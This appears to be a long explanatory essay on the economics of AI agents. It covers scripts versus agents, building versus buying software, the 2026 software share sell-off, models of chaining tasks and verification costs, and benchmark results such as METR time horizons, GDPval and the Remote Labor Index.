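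As coding agents get faster, these designs become more alike. If an agent could repair a script in a second, the program could in effect rewrite itself while handling a customer, as Cao's agents do. The two sides would still disagree about whether to keep the code and have someone read it.

### When a script costs less than an agent

The choice also depends on cost, which a few invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose an agent costs $0.20 each time it does a job. A script for the same job costs $40 to build and $10 a month to maintain, and its runs cost almost nothing. Over $m$ months, the script becomes cheaper once the total number of runs exceeds

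$$n = \frac{40 + 10m}{0.20} = 200 + 50m$$

In the first month, the script is cheaper after 250 runs. Over a year it is cheaper after 800, or about 67 a month.

| Job | Runs in a year | Agent | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly stock report | 12 | $2.40 | $160 |
| Refunds at a small shop | 800 | $160 | $160 |
| Refunds at a large shop | 10,000 | $2,000 | $160 |

Agents are cheaper for rare jobs and for varied ones. If the shop gets 100 kinds of unusual request, each 20 times a year, an agent handles them all for $400, while 100 scripts would cost $16,000. Agents also have a cost advantage when the job keeps changing. If a supplier redesigns its order form every month and the shop has to rebuild its script each time, the script must run 250 times every month to pay for itself, instead of 50 times a month after the first month.

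Mistakes and exceptions can matter more than any of these prices. Suppose the refund script passes one case in ten to a clerk, at $5 a case. That adds an average of $0.50 to each run, so an agent that could settle every case for $0.20 would be cheaper at any volume. But if the agent wrongly pays a $40 refund once in 100 runs, its errors cost an average of $0.40 a run, twice as much as running it. It may work best for the script to handle the ordinary cases and an agent to take the remaining tenth. The agent would then add only $0.02 to the average run and, if it made no costly errors, the pair would be cheaper than the agent alone after about 278 runs in the first month.

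Falling AI prices make scripts cheaper as well as agents, because models also write the scripts. They therefore favour agents only to the extent that a script's cost is human time, such as the time an engineer spends reviewing changes. Prices have fallen quickly. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) report in *The Customer Is the Builder* that the cheapest way to solve at least 60% of the tasks on one coding benchmark cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. If the agent's price fell to $0.02 a run and nothing else changed, the script would need 2,500 runs to pay for itself in the first month. If building and maintaining the script also became ten times cheaper, it would still need 250 runs.

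### Building software instead of buying it

A shop whose agent writes a refund program still runs conventional software. It may no longer need the company that used to sell it some, though. Malo and colleagues compare the costs over a period of $T$ months. Building is the better choice when

$$B + V + M + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_t + m_t) + \lambda F + \Delta < \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t + I + A + S$$

The left side contains the costs of writing the program ($B$), verifying it ($V$) and moving to it ($M$), the monthly costs of hosting ($h_t$) and maintenance ($m_t$), and the expected cost of failures ($\lambda F$). The right side contains the vendor's monthly price ($p_t$) and the costs of integration ($I$), administration ($A$) and lock-in ($S$). The term $\Delta$ covers things that are hard to price, such as trust, and can favour either choice. The $40 figure for the script above included only $B$ and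 $m_t$, which is why the script looked cheap.

A customer has to copy only the functions it uses, such as cropping and background removal in a professional image editor. Copying a whole product is much harder, as the Craft suite shows. In autumn 2026 its developers, working heavily with agents, started open-source versions of 12 products, including Photoshop, Word and Excel. According to Malo and colleagues, the suite had 2.6 million lines of code after 12 days, but the median rating in its own roadmaps was 50% ready for real work.

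So far there is little sign of a general move away from buying software. Malo and colleagues found that in US national accounts, packaged software rose from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. These figures value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they would not change if a team built three times as much for the same salaries. But in a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functionality with coding agents. The survey did not measure how much spending this displaced or whether the replacements were reliable.

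### How investors judged software firms in 2026

Investors sold software shares well before spending figures could show whether agents would replace conventional software. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, and Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) reported that software shares were already falling by 18 January. On 30 January Anthropic added 11 plugins, including one for reviewing contracts and tracking compliance. Thomson Reuters then lost about 15% of its value, LegalZoom nearly 20%, and Salesforce, Adobe and DocuSign between 7% and 11%, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. Software and services companies in the S&P 500 lost $830 billion in market value in a week, according to a Reuters figure cited in ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*.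 By late February software shares were a third below their peak the previous year, according to Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*.

Investors who sold software stocks had at least two fears. Fortune (2026) noted that earlier falls came when it seemed businesses might use AI to write their own substitutes for products such as Salesforce. This time, investors worried about agents that could do the work themselves. *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026) reported that some investors saw the plugins as a potential replacement for widely used business products.

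A Cowork plugin is a package of instructions, connections to other tools and helper agents. According to Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*, users tell Claude which tools and data to draw on, so the agent still relies on much of the existing software. For some of the plugins it announced on 24 February, Anthropic worked with the companies whose products the plugins use, including the financial data provider FactSet, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Links AI Agent With Tools for Investment Banking, HR* (2026).

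A share price reflects the profits investors expect a company to earn over many years, so it can fall a long way without any customer leaving. In a simple textbook model, a share that pays $D$ next year is worth $D/(r-g)$, where $r$ is the return investors require and $g$ is the rate at which the payment grows. If $D$ is $1, $r$ is 9% and $g$ is 5%, the share is worth $25. If investors come to expect growth of 3% instead, it is worth $16.67, a third less. A fall of that size could therefore come from either slower expected growth or mass cancellations. According to Tunguz (2026), shares in software companies growing faster than 20% a year had risen in 2026, while shares in slower-growing ones, including Adobe and Salesforce, had fallen.

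An event study estimates how a share would normally move with the market, then measures how far it departs from that in the days around an announcement, which is its abnormal return. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applied this method to 31 companies around several announcements, including Anthropic's on 24 February. The companies included eight vendors that service old computer systems and 16 financial firms that rely on such systems. In the three trading days around Anthropic's announcement, the vendors' abnormal returns were close to zero on average, and the financial firms did worse. If investors thought agents would take over the vendors' work, one might have expected the vendors to do worse than the financial firms, which would presumably save money. Trading volume roughly doubled for the vendors, but also for the comparison group, so the increase may reflect a more general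 burst of trading.

Isolating one cause was especially hard that month. Fortune (2026) reported that a coding assistant OpenAI released in the first week of February also put pressure on software shares. Valens Research's *AI-induced volatility continues to roil the market* (2026) reported that prices fell further in late February after a research paper described a hypothetical scenario of AI disruption.

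Markets have also overreacted before. According to Tunguz, LinkedIn lost 43% of its value and Tableau 49% on 5 February 2016, but the wider fall reversed within weeks. Investors then were reacting to weak sales forecasts, though, and nobody doubted that companies would keep buying software. The Economist's *Why software stocks like Salesforce, Workday, SAP and ServiceNow are getting pummelled* gave reasons to think they still will. Software firms can spread a program's cost over many customers and are better than those customers at using AI to write code.

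### Replacing a product and replacing its users

Share prices and spending figures don't show what happens to the people who use the software. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a retailer pays a vendor $100 a month for each of its 100 refund clerks to use a customer-service program. If the retailer has an agent write a substitute program, the vendor loses $10,000 a month and all 100 clerks keep their jobs. If the retailer instead keeps the vendor's program, lets an agent handle half the requests through it, and dismisses 50 clerks, the vendor loses only $5,000 a month.

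The vendor could recover that $5,000 by charging for the agent's work instead of for each clerk's access, as in Cao's agent-as-a-service. At $0.50 a request, the agent would need to resolve 10,000 requests a month. An investor looking only at sales would then see no change, although half the clerks had gone.

The same company can replace both the software it buys and the work its employees do. Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, replaced Salesforce and Workday with its own software and used an AI chatbot to handle work that had previously required 700 employees, according to Dubach's *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*. Software for Days cites a Bloomberg report that Klarna rolled back its customer-service AI in 2025 because quality had declined. Klarna could return customer service to people without buying Salesforce again.

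## When does linking steps together remove the need for a worker?

Economists usually analyse automation by dividing production into tasks and assuming that each task goes to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives the example of a smartphone, which has to be designed, fitted with a battery and screen that someone has made, assembled and sold. The assembly could go to craft workers, less skilled workers or robots. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that between 1980 and 2016, a group of American workers that lost 10% of its tasks to automation saw its wages fall by 12% relative to other groups.

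In this model, a firm can decide about each task separately, because the cost of automating one doesn't depend on who does the next. This describes agents poorly, because someone usually has to check an agent's work, and one check can cover several steps if the agent does them in a row. The same step can therefore be cheap to automate in one job and expensive in another, depending on the steps around it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds a model of automation around this idea.

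### The cost of an AI chain

In the model, a firm must complete a series of steps in a fixed order. In one example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. She could do every step by hand, or use AI only for the draft and check it. She could also have AI fetch the data, analyse it and write the draft, and check only the draft. Those three steps would form an AI chain, in which AI automates the fetching and analysis and augments the drafting.

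AI succeeds at step $i$ with probability

$$q_i = \alpha^{d_i}$$

where $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, is the general quality of the AI and $d_i$ is the difficulty of the step. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, AI succeeds 90% of the time at a step of difficulty 1 and 31% of the time at a step of difficulty 11, which is as hard as eleven of the easier steps in a row.

If the output fails the check, the worker has the AI try again until it succeeds. A step with a 90% success rate takes 1.11 attempts on average. Each attempt costs the worker $t^A$ minutes of prompting and checking, so a single step takes her $t^A/q$ minutes on average. A chain that runs from step $\ell$ to step $r$ succeeds only if every step in it does, but she checks only the last one, so its expected cost is

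$$\frac{t_r^A}{q_\ell \times q_{\ell+1} \times \dots \times q_r}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst at the kettle retailer reports on breakages. Checking a finished report takes her 10 minutes, and AI succeeds at the analysis and the drafting 90% of the time each. Both steps go right 81% of the time, so she spends an average of 10/0.81, or 12.3, minutes checking for each correct report.

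Someone also has to fetch the delivery records. The analyst can do it in 4 minutes. AI gets it right 95% of the time, but checking the records takes her 5 minutes, or 5.3 once failures are counted, so under the standard model she does this step herself. If AI fetches the records as part of the chain, though, she never reviews them separately. The chain's success rate falls to 77%, but the time it takes her rises by only 0.65 minutes, to 13.0. AI therefore does the step, even though the analyst would be faster if the step stood alone. She would keep it only if AI's success rate at fetching were below about 76%, because the extra failed reports would then take more time than the 4 minutes she saved.

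Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example, with these costs in units of the worker's time:

| Step | By hand | One AI check | AI success rate | AI with its own check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm chooses the cheaper option for each step separately, the worker keeps the first two steps and the total cost is 35.4. Having AI do all three steps in a chain costs 15.6, even though AI fails at the middle step 70% of the time. Chaining only the middle and last steps would raise their combined cost from 10.4 to 14.8. The middle step goes to AI because it connects the first step to the cheap check at the end. If a person did the middle step, the first step alone would cost the firm at least 25.

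Demirer and colleagues prove that linking steps together can remove the need for a worker at a step, however much better the worker is at it than AI, if the neighbouring steps are suitable. They also prove that a step given to AI never goes back to a person when AI becomes more reliable at that step or its neighbours, if the firm doesn't rearrange the rest of the work.

### Why the order of steps matters

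Two jobs with the same steps can benefit differently from AI, depending on the order of the steps. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two easy steps and two hard steps like the middle one in the table. Each easy step costs 8 by hand. AI succeeds at it 70% of the time, and each check of its work costs 6. If easy and hard steps alternate, the cheapest plan is to do everything by hand, at a cost of 28. If the two easy steps come first, AI can do both with a single check at the end, which costs 12.2 on average including retries, and the total falls to 24.2.

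For some workflows a simple formula captures the effect of order. If every AI check costs one unit and no step takes less than one unit by hand, the only part of their "fragmentation index" that depends on order is the sum of the products of neighbouring success rates:

$$q_1q_2 + q_2q_3 + \dots + q_{m-1}q_m$$

The larger this sum, the cheaper the workflow tends to be. With success rates of 90%, 20%, 90% and 20%, the sum is 0.54. Putting the two 90% steps next to each other raises it to 1.03, which lowers the index by about half the cost of a check. The index only approximates the true minimum cost, which can be up to four times as high.

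Teaching and tutoring show how this might work in practice. In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham reports that the researchers compare lecturers with tutors. Lecturers prepare material in advance and can hand AI several steps at once, while tutors go back and forth with a student. The two jobs involve similar activities, but tutoring has few uninterrupted runs of steps that AI could do. Peyman Shahidi, one of the researchers, told Burnham that a single very hard step would "undermine the entire operation". This isn't always so, as the example with the 30% step shows, because a firm may accept many failed attempts to avoid an expensive check.

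### Why small improvements can change nothing

The model also explains why steady progress in AI might have little effect on a job for years and then change it quickly. Demirer and colleagues consider a hard step of difficulty 11 followed by an easy step of difficulty 1. Doing the steps by hand costs 6 and 8 respectively, while checking the AI's work on them costs 3.5 and 4. As AI quality rises, the cheapest arrangement changes twice.

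| AI quality ($\alpha$) | Success rate on the hard step | Cheapest arrangement | Worker's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | under 0.1% | Person does both | 14.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.4% | AI does the easy step | 12.7 |
| 0.80 | 9% | AI does the easy step | 11.0 |
| 0.90 | 31% | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | 57% | AI does both in a chain | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | 90% | AI does both in a chain | 4.5 |

When AI quality is below 0.5, improving it saves no time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, improvement speeds up only the easy step, so going from 0.8 to 0.9 saves about half a unit of time. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 saves almost six units.

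At 0.92, the worker's total time barely changes, but how she spends it does. Just below that point she spends 6 units of time doing the hard step and 4.3 checking the easy one, while just above it she spends all her time checking the chain. A manager who looked only at costs would not notice that she had stopped doing either step herself. The savings come later, because each further improvement now makes both steps more reliable.

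Demirer and colleagues compare this with steam engines, electricity and computers, which brought modest gains until firms reorganised production around them. Economists call the pattern a productivity J-curve, because measured productivity may dip before it rises. The model accounts for the delayed rise but not the dip, because its firm always picks the cheapest arrangement and pays nothing to switch, so the firm's costs never go up as AI improves. Shahidi told Burnham that the costs of adopting AI outweigh the gains until a firm reaches the threshold. That may well be true, but those costs would have to come from something outside the model, such as retraining staff.

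### Where one job ends and the next begins

So far the worker keeps the same job and spends her time differently. Over a longer period, a firm can also change how it divides tasks among workers. Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's wage depends on all the skills her job requires, and that she earns it for every hour, including hours of work that needs little skill. Their example is a professor who earns a professor's wage while wiping the board.

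Splitting jobs into narrower ones avoids paying for idle skill, but then one worker has to pass the work to the next. The university could hire someone cheaper to wipe the board, but the lecture would have to wait while the professor found that person and explained what to do. The model calls this time a hand-off cost, and it varies with the point at which the work changes hands. A signed-off design is easy to pass on, while a half-finished investigation takes a long time to explain. For a job containing a set of tasks, the wage bill is

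$$(\text{total skill}) \times (\text{total task time} + \text{hand-off time})$$

Their example has three tasks, which at the kettle retailer might be diagnosing a faulty batch, listing the affected orders and writing to customers. The diagnosis needs 3 units of skill and one hour, plus three hours to explain it if someone else takes over. The list needs 1 unit of skill and two hours, plus half an hour to hand it off. The letters need 2 units of skill and two hours. The cheapest design gives one worker the diagnosis and the list and another the letters, at a cost of 18.

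Suppose AI takes over one of the tasks but leaves a check that needs 0.2 units of skill and 0.2 hours, while the hand-off times stay the same. The effect on jobs depends on which task it takes over.

| Task AI takes over | Cheapest division of work | Wage cost | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two jobs: diagnosis with list, letters | 18.0 | 5.5 |
| Diagnosis | Three jobs, one for each task | 7.1 | 7.7 |
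| Letters | One job | 13.4 | 3.2 |

If AI writes the letters, the first worker can check them, and the retailer no longer needs the second. If AI does the diagnosis, costs fall much further, but total hours rise. This is because a low-paid checker now explains the problem instead of an expert, so the retailer can afford to let the explanation take three hours. Demirer and colleagues also expect AI to shorten hand-offs, for example by summarising what has happened so far. If the explanation took half an hour, the total would be 5.2 hours, close to the original 5.5.

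Demirer and colleagues therefore make no prediction about whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower. Their model also holds the amount of output and the list of steps fixed, so it leaves out any extra demand or new tasks that AI creates.

### What the data show

Their empirical work tests only the part of the model in which jobs stay the same, since they think too little time has passed for firms to redesign jobs. They took about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and treated each task as a step. They used human ratings from an earlier study to determine whether AI could do each step, and records of which tasks people brought to Claude, published in the Anthropic Economic Index, to determine whether people were using AI for it. O*NET doesn't record the order of the steps, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each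 occupation's steps in sequence.

If firms use AI in chains, the steps done with AI should come in runs of consecutive steps. In the February 2026 version of the paper, the average run was 1.45 steps long, noticeably longer than when the researchers shuffled the steps at random. But runs this short leave little room for automation as the model defines it, because a person checks the last step of every chain. At most about three in ten of these AI steps could have gone unchecked.

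The researchers also compared similar steps in different occupations to see whether people were more likely to use AI for a step when they used it for the steps on either side. The probability was about 12 percentage points higher for each neighbouring step done with AI, but the difference fell to 4 to 6 points when they compared steps within the same family of occupations or the same type of activity. Steps two places away made almost no difference after those adjustments.

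The researchers also predicted that people would use AI for fewer steps when the steps AI could do were scattered. In the data, firefighting supervisors, sales engineers and history teachers each have 25 steps, and AI could help with 32% of them, but people use AI for a larger share of steps in the occupations where those steps are next to each other. The relationship held across all occupations when the researchers included steps for which AI needs additional software. They found no reliable effect when they counted only steps that a language model could speed up by itself.

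The order of the steps is the weakest part of the data. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to order the steps using ten differently worded prompts, any two versions agreed on about 80% of pairs, but they could agree and still be wrong. A language model may also tend to put similar steps next to each other. If AI is good at one step, it is probably good at similar ones, so this tendency alone could produce runs of adjacent steps done with AI, even if no one had chained them together.

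In the October version, Demirer and colleagues added 13,482 steps from 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, and found the same three patterns. Practitioners had documented the order of these steps, which removes the doubt about the order. But the AI labels are less certain, because the business data don't show where people use AI. The researchers instead copied each step's label from the O*NET task with the most similar description. Two adjacent steps with similar wording can match the same task and get the same label, which would also create runs. This matching labeled only 4% of the business steps as done with AI, compared with 13% in O*NET.

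The conversations with Claude also can't show whether a person checked the work between steps, which is what distinguishes a chain from several separate uses of AI. When the researchers looked only at steps that Anthropic classed as automated, the neighbour effects were smaller and often not statistically significant. They describe their results as suggestive rather than causal, which seems right, because the data fit both the chaining model and a simpler explanation, that people use AI for related kinds of work.

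### Does one check cover the whole chain?

The model's most important assumption is that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that checking might take longer as a chain grows, but argue that chaining would still be worthwhile if the extra time were less than the added step would take on its own.

The analyst's report shows why the true limit is a little tighter. Suppose that when AI fetches the records, she has to spend extra time checking that the figures come from the right month. She has to do this on every attempt, including the failed ones, so letting AI fetch the records is worthwhile only if the extra checking takes less than 2.6 minutes, even though fetching them herself takes 4. If she can be sure only by fetching the records again, she gains nothing.

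The assumption that checking time is fixed matters more as chains get longer. If every step succeeds with probability $q$ and a 10-minute check covers the whole chain, the cost formula implies that the cheapest chain has about $1/(1-q)$ steps. Longer chains fail too often, and shorter ones spread the check over too few steps. The table compares this case with one where each step adds a minute to the check.

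| Success rate per step | Best chain, fixed check | Worker's minutes per step | Best chain, check grows | Worker's minutes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 steps | 2.9 | 6 steps | 5.0 |
| 99% | 100 steps | 0.27 | 27 steps | 1.8 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 steps | 0.027 | 95 steps | 1.2 |

If a check takes the same time however many steps are linked, making the AI ten times as reliable cuts the worker's time to about a tenth. If the check gets longer with each added step, she must spend at least one minute a step, however reliable the AI becomes. At 99.9% reliability, a firm with 100,000 steps a month would need 45 hours of checking in the first case and about 2,000 in the second. The first is part of one job, and the second is about a dozen full-time jobs.

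Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think the second case will be more typical. They argue that the cost of having AI do a task falls quickly as computing power grows, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience, which grow far more slowly. They say chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because people can judge the output in seconds. Agents that work longer on more important tasks produce results that take much longer to judge, so the shortage of people to check them limits how much value firms get.

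Such a shortage doesn't guarantee that checkers keep their jobs. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to be tempted to skip the check, because a firm that uses unverified work keeps the savings while its customers and others bear part of the harm from hidden mistakes. They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing it, and AI often takes over entry-level work first.

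Using another AI as the checker may not solve the problem, because it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent gets 100 refunds wrong and a checking model normally misses 10% of errors. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, 10 bad refunds get through. If both models misread the refund policy in the same way in 40 of those cases, the checker misses all 40 and 10% of the other 60, so 46 get through.

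These arguments come from a theoretical model, and verification is not always hard. Lean already makes proofs easy to check, and tests can partly verify code, so verification seems likely to limit agents most in work such as refund decisions, which no program can check.

Demirer and colleagues also assume that the check catches every failure. This matters little when a chain usually succeeds. If the analyst missed one bad report in ten, about 3% of the reports she approved would be wrong. In their example with the 30% step, however, the chain succeeds only 26% of the time, so the worker has to reject nearly three bad outputs for every good one. If she missed a tenth of the bad ones, more than a fifth of the work she approved would be wrong. The saving from 35.4 to 15.6 therefore depends on the worker catching every bad output.

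### When one mistake spoils the product

Failed attempts in the chaining model take time, but they never reach a customer. Other economic models focus on the damage a mistake does to the finished product. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) studies production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can ruin the result. Kremer named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply together, a careful worker is worth most alongside other careful workers, so firms tend to group them together and wages rise steeply with skill. The economist Alex Imas applies the idea to single jobs in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, with the example that nobody wants a drummer who is "mostly on the beat".

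Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, she can spend more time on the others and do them better. Suppose she has two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of her day she gives it, and the quality of the product is the two multiplied together. If she splits her day evenly, she does each task at 50% quality and the product's quality is 25%. If a machine then takes over one task and does it at only 40%, which is worse than her 50%, she can do the other at 100%, and the product's quality rises to 40%.

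As in the chaining model, a firm may give a machine a task that a person does better. But here, automating one task makes the worker more valuable in the other. A machine that could do the second task at 80% would have far outperformed her when she split her day between the two. Now using it would lower the product from 40% to 32%, so the firm would replace her only if her wage exceeded the value of the lost quality. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' incomes can rise when a firm automates part of their work, and that measures of AI exposure exaggerate job losses if they just add up the tasks AI could do. They also find that a firm may need to automate several tasks together before any of the automation is profitable, so change can come suddenly even if machines improve gradually.

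Demirer and colleagues also distrust simple exposure scores, but in their model the scores can be wrong in either direction. People may keep steps that suit AI if those steps are scattered, and AI may take over seemingly safe steps because of the steps next to them. In a chain, automating the neighbouring steps makes it easier for AI to take over a person's step as well. In the O-ring model, by contrast, automating the rest of the work lets the person concentrate on the remaining step, and a machine has to be much better to replace her.

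Which effect is stronger probably depends on how easily a firm can catch a mistake and start again. An agent can redraft a letter until a clerk approves it, so the steps before approval fit the chaining model well. A refund to the wrong customer is much harder to take back. If a shop wants a clerk to approve each payment before it goes out, the chain has to stop there, however reliable the agent is at the steps on either side.

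## How much work can agents finish without help in controlled tests?

The success rate of each step is an input to the chaining model. Researchers estimate such rates by giving agents work that people have already done, and the results depend heavily on the kind of work and on who judges it. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded at about half of the software tasks that take a person two hours. It matched or beat professionals on about 40% of office assignments and completed fewer than 2% of freelance projects to a standard a client would accept.

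### The length of task an agent can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, grades tasks by how long they take people. It pays skilled programmers, machine-learning researchers and security specialists to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at the same task, and a program can score the results because every task has clear criteria for success. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

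$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the agent succeeds, $t$ is the time a person needs, and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, $h$, is the task length, in human time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long an agent can keep running. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

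Suppose an agent has a horizon of 40 hours and $k$ is 1. It would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person ten hours, 90% of those that take about four and a half hours, and 99% of those that take 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Models then could not reliably do even the work of a remote assistant, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025). In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours (range 5.3 to 66 hours), and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative.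 The range was so wide because METR had few tasks left that were long enough for the model to fail.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase every year. If the shape of the curve stayed the same, the agent in the example above would go from 99% reliability on 24-minute tasks to the same reliability on 40-hour tasks in about two years.

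The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if METR's human times were all too long or too short by the typical difference between one person and another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. This is more of a concern for the new set of tasks because its human times are mostly estimates.

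Equal steps on the chart also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models, and finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

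METR counts work as a single long task only if it can't easily be split up. It would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, much of the Fermat project was many shorter tasks, so the agents' eleven days of work don't imply an eleven-day time horizon.

### Office work and freelance projects

*GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and customer service representatives. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into assignments, each with a written request and usually some reference files. An assignment takes a person about seven hours on average and might produce a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a care plan. Another professional from the same occupation compares the model's version with the human one, without knowing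 which is which.

The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work is at least as good. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in September 2025, just under 50%. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

GDPval assignments include nearly everything the model needs, and the model submits its work once. It doesn't have to find out what the client wants or revise a draft after criticism. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests so that it had to work out more of the context itself.

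The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that clients have already paid for. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, collected 240 of them from freelancers, along with each client's brief and files and the work the freelancer delivered. The projects include product animations, building plans, video games and data dashboards. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost about $630. Evaluators compared the agent's version with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as equally good.

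In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Nearly half of the failures involved poor quality, and over a third were incomplete, such as a video that stopped far too early. Some files were empty or would not open. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data visualisation.

GPT-5 took all three tests in the second half of 2025:

| Test | Work | Who judged it | GPT-5's result |
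|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Software tasks with clear criteria | Mostly a program | 50% success at about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GDPval | Professional documents, about 7 hours each | Professionals, comparing blind | As good or better in about 40% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, about 29 hours each | Evaluators applying a client's standards | 1.7% acceptable |

The freelance projects were longer, but length can't explain the whole difference. GPT-5 mainly produces text and code, so it is well suited to spreadsheets and memos, but an architect's plan or an animation requires specialised programs and visual judgement. One bad component can also spoil a whole project, as in the O-ring model, so an agent that does most of a video game well still fails.

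Agents have improved so much since October 2025 that the 2.5% is a poor guide to current ones, but their performance is still uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a mathematics test), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (a set of unfamiliar puzzles) and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of ordinary computer use). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of its employees.

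### The jobs that tests leave out

Most tests of agents are more like METR's than like a freelance project. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, examined 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They used GPT-5 to match a sample of the tasks to occupations in O*NET, then compared the results with the number of people in the United States who do each kind of work. When people checked 90 of the matches by hand, they agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time.

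The tasks were overwhelmingly about computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of American workers. Other fields also do most of their work on computers but appear rarely:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues found the same imbalance in skills. The tasks concentrated on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Very few involved dealing with other people, which nearly every job requires. More than a quarter of the tasks needed only one skill. GDPval had the broadest coverage of any single benchmark, but it included fewer than half of the occupational categories.

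Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, since researchers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and check. They acknowledge that good programming agents could speed up work in many other fields. Few people have measured how well agents do legal or management work, so the gaps don't mean that agents are bad at it. Employers can infer less from a high benchmark score about legal work than about programming.

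Even in software, agents succeeded far less often on tasks with more steps. Wang and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of steps rather than by how long people take, because that time also depends on people's ability. They advise splitting a task until each part is simple enough for the agent to do reliably. Many of the runs used older models, so the point at which success drops has probably moved since.

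### Work without an automatic check

The November update to METR's chart included a few tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

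One likely cause is how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model's successful attempts at many problems, which is easy when a program can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics and might not extend to work that is harder to check. Consistent with this, METR (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

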